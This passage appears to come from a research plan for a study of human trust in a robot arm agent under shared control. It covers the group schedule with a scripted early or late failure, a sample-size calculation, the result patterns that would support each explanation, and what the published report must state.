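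With shared control, a participant who sees the arm going wrong may also stop it before an accident happens. This plan gives everyone the same accident and then the same error to correct. The agent first swings the arm sideways without warning and knocks over a cup already on the tray, too quickly for anyone to intervene. It then heads for the wrong side of the table until the time runs out, so the participant has to take over to deliver the cup she is carrying.

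If a participant is steering, the software delays the accident until she lets go. Some people may never let go, so they won't see the accident. The researchers should still include them in their assigned group, because leaving out the people who steer most would make that group look more trusting. After the run, everyone describes what went wrong and whose fault it was.

### The schedule

The researchers randomly assign people to three groups. The first two groups differ in when the agent fails, and the third gets no questions during the run.

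| Time | Activity | Early failure | Late failure | Early failure, no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 minutes before the run | Instructions, background questions, 5 cups alone, 6 practice cups with the agent, Jian checklist | 12 items | 12 items | 12 items |
| 0:00 to 1:30 | Cups 1 to 3 | 3 ratings | 3 ratings | None |
| 1:30 to 2:00 | Cup 4 | **Failure**, 1 rating | 1 rating | **Failure** |
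| 2:00 to 7:30 | Cups 5 to 15 | 11 ratings | 11 ratings | None |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Cup 16 | 1 rating | **Failure**, 1 rating | None |
| 8:00 to 10:00 | Cups 17 to 20 | 4 ratings | 4 ratings | None |
| 16 minutes after the run | Jian checklist, questions about the failure, 5 cups alone, interview | 12 items | 12 items | 12 items |

During the run, people in the first two groups rate the statement "I can trust the agent" 20 times on a scale from 1 to 7. After every second cup, they also rate their confidence that they could do the task well without the agent.

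Until cup 16, the late-failure group shows how trust develops when nothing goes wrong. After the run, its checklist scores show whether a late failure affects the final survey more than an early one, as the slalom experiments by Desai and colleagues would suggest. Each person does only one run with the agent, because someone who has seen it fail once may expect it to fail again.

The comparison between the first two groups ends at cup 16, five and a half minutes after the early failure. If trust is still lower in the early-failure group, the researchers can only say that the loss lasted at least that long. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a firefighting game in which a robot declined to help its human teammate immediately. It recommends running such experiments longer to see whether trust recovers without an explanation. It also found that people with more negative attitudes toward robots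 recovered less trust, so the background questions should cover those attitudes.

The third group shows whether the questions themselves affect steering or final trust. All three groups complete the checklist before the run, so the design can't show whether the checklist makes people more watchful.

Throughout the run, the software records the participant's command, the agent's command and the arm's actual movement 20 times a second. It keeps calculating the agent's command while she is steering, so the researchers can see when she took over from an agent that was about to go the right way. It also records the exact time of the failure and of every question and answer.

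### How many people to recruit

The number of participants depends on which difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, a common approximation is

participants per group = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)².

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. The betting scores provide numbers for two possible comparisons:

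| Comparison with people who saw no failure or an immediate recovery | Difference | Standard deviation | Participants per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score just after the gripper failure | 4.71 | 4.23 | 13 |
| Score after two more successes | 0.70 | 1.20 | 48 |

The first row compares the gripper failure with a video of a success. The second compares all five kinds of failure together with all the videos that ended in success. Each standard deviation is an average across the two sides of the comparison. The one in the first row comes from the published standard errors, which imply more variation after failures than Violette and colleagues state in their text.

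Detecting the initial drop would therefore take 26 people in two groups, but detecting what remained of the drop after two successes would take 96. People who had seen a failure ended up more confident in the robot than they had been at the start, but still less confident than people who had not. Without a comparison group, a researcher would have concluded that the failure had no lasting effect.

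Since the laboratory wants to know how long the loss of trust lasts, it needs 48 people in each group. Its main comparison is the change from cup 3 to cup 6, after two successful cups. The starting point should be the last rating before the failure, because trust may rise during the first few cups, as it did after the first success in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. Numbers from a pilot with the actual arm should replace the borrowed ones. If the difference is half as large, the study will need four times as many people.

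The studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed also had a median of 48 participants, but in total rather than per group. Laboratories must also expect to lose some data. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports that technical problems with a robot made the data from 10 of 24 participants unusable. At that rate, this study would have to recruit 83 people per group. If only 10 percent are lost, it needs 54 per group, or 162 in total, which takes about 122 hours at 45 minutes each. A laboratory that can't run that many sessions should test only whether trust falls.

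### What each pattern would mean

Before collecting data, the researchers write down which results would support each explanation. Each entry describes the early-failure group compared with the late-failure group.

| Explanation | Trust rating | Self-confidence rating | Steering on cup 4 | Steering on cups 5 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of trust | Falls | Unchanged | Rises | Rises |
| Loss of self-confidence | Unchanged | Falls | Rises | Falls |
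| Error correction only | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged |

Steering on cup 4 can't distinguish the explanations, because anyone who wants to save the cup has to take over. Steering on the later cups is more informative, because the agent is working properly again. A participant who blames herself for the accident may leave more of the steering to the agent, while one who blames the agent may leave less.

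Some results won't match any row. If trust falls but later steering doesn't change, the researchers should report lower trust without lower reliance, which is quite possible given the effort of taking over. If average trust and self-confidence ratings both fall, their effects on steering could cancel out. Some people may also have lost only trust and others only self-confidence, so the researchers should check how often both ratings fell in the same person.

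The researchers also have to define "unchanged" trust, because a non-significant difference may only mean that the sample was too small. If changes in the trust rating have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two groups of 48 extends about half a point on either side of the estimate. The researchers could call trust unchanged if the whole interval lies within one point of zero.

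Making predictions before seeing the results matters most when a behaviour could plausibly mean opposite things, because someone who chose an interpretation afterwards could explain any outcome. Ficke and colleagues treat a quick response to an agent's message as a sign of low trust, because a distrustful person may be more alert. The researchers who reanalysed the slalom data instead expected people who had lost trust to respond slowly to warnings.

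### Adapting guidance written for other tasks

Of the 16 guidelines from Vereschak and colleagues, those on stakes, self-confidence and sample size apply to shared control with little change. But the guidelines were written for systems that make recommendations, so some of the behavioural measures need adapting. Accepting a bad recommendation is similar to leaving an error uncorrected, and rejecting a good one is similar to overriding a correct movement. The "switch ratio" is how often people who first disagreed with the system then followed its recommendation. Steering has no equivalent because the participant never states her initial decision. The agent could wait for a second at the start of some cups so that her first push shows where she wants to go, but this wouldn't show where people who don't push want to go.

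They also report evidence that advice systems should be at least 60 to 70 percent accurate, since at lower accuracy a study may measure distrust instead of trust. They expect this threshold to depend on the setting. It is probably too low for a robot arm, because a person can ignore bad advice but may not be able to stop an arm from knocking over a cup.

Their advice to control people's initial expectations is useful here, and the six practice cups partly control them. The instructions should describe the agent in the same words to everyone and give no success rate, because participants might repeat that number as their trust rating. If the aim were to evaluate a finished product, raising expectations beforehand could bias the result.

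Only parts of the toolkits for human-agent teams suit this study, too. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes US Army software that offers about 40 self-report measures. Before the experiment begins, researchers choose which measures to use at each stage, which is also a sensible way to plan a study with a robot arm. The software's other module analyses who talks to whom in a crew, so it would not help with one person using a joystick. Ficke and colleagues' eight criteria for choosing measures are easier to transfer. They include how well a measure distinguishes trust from other states, how much it disrupts the task and how often it provides data. By those criteria, the laboratory could reasonably leave out heart and skin sensors, which would add cost without showing why a participant took over.

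### What the published report must state

The published report should define trust and reliance. Only 22 of the 83 papers that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed defined trust. Their review describes reliance as following a recommendation in one place and as asking for one in another, which can confuse readers.

Readers also need the exact wording and timing of every question, any changes to published scales, and reliability results from the study's own participants. More than half of the papers with multi-question scales used altered versions, often without describing the changes. For the steering data, the report should give the rule for sharing control, the definition of an override, and the results when the person and the agent each steered alone.

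The report should describe the failure in enough detail for another laboratory to reproduce it, and state whether the robot acknowledged its error. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) found that the type of failure, the order of failures and the robot's awareness of them all affected how people saw a collaborative robot. The report should also state how much money people could lose, how much they lost, and how many recognised the failure as the agent's.

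The report should give the number of people recruited, excluded and analysed in each group, with the reasons for exclusion. Someone who hasn't seen the ratings should decide whether a technical fault disqualifies a participant. The report should also show the full trust curve with confidence intervals, the results of every planned measure, and any changes to the plan. For example, Violette and colleagues explain that they added two kinds of mistake after many participants thought the thermos video showed a success.

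The researchers should not present higher trust as an improvement in itself. Neubauer and colleagues' software displays high trust in green and low trust in red, but they acknowledge that the colours may need to change because trust can be too high. The researchers should also limit their conclusions to the situations that participants experienced. Walker and colleagues argue that experience with automation depends on the range of situations a person has encountered, not just on time or distance. Twenty deliveries to the same tray cover very few situations, so the results may not apply to an arm that pours hot coffee.
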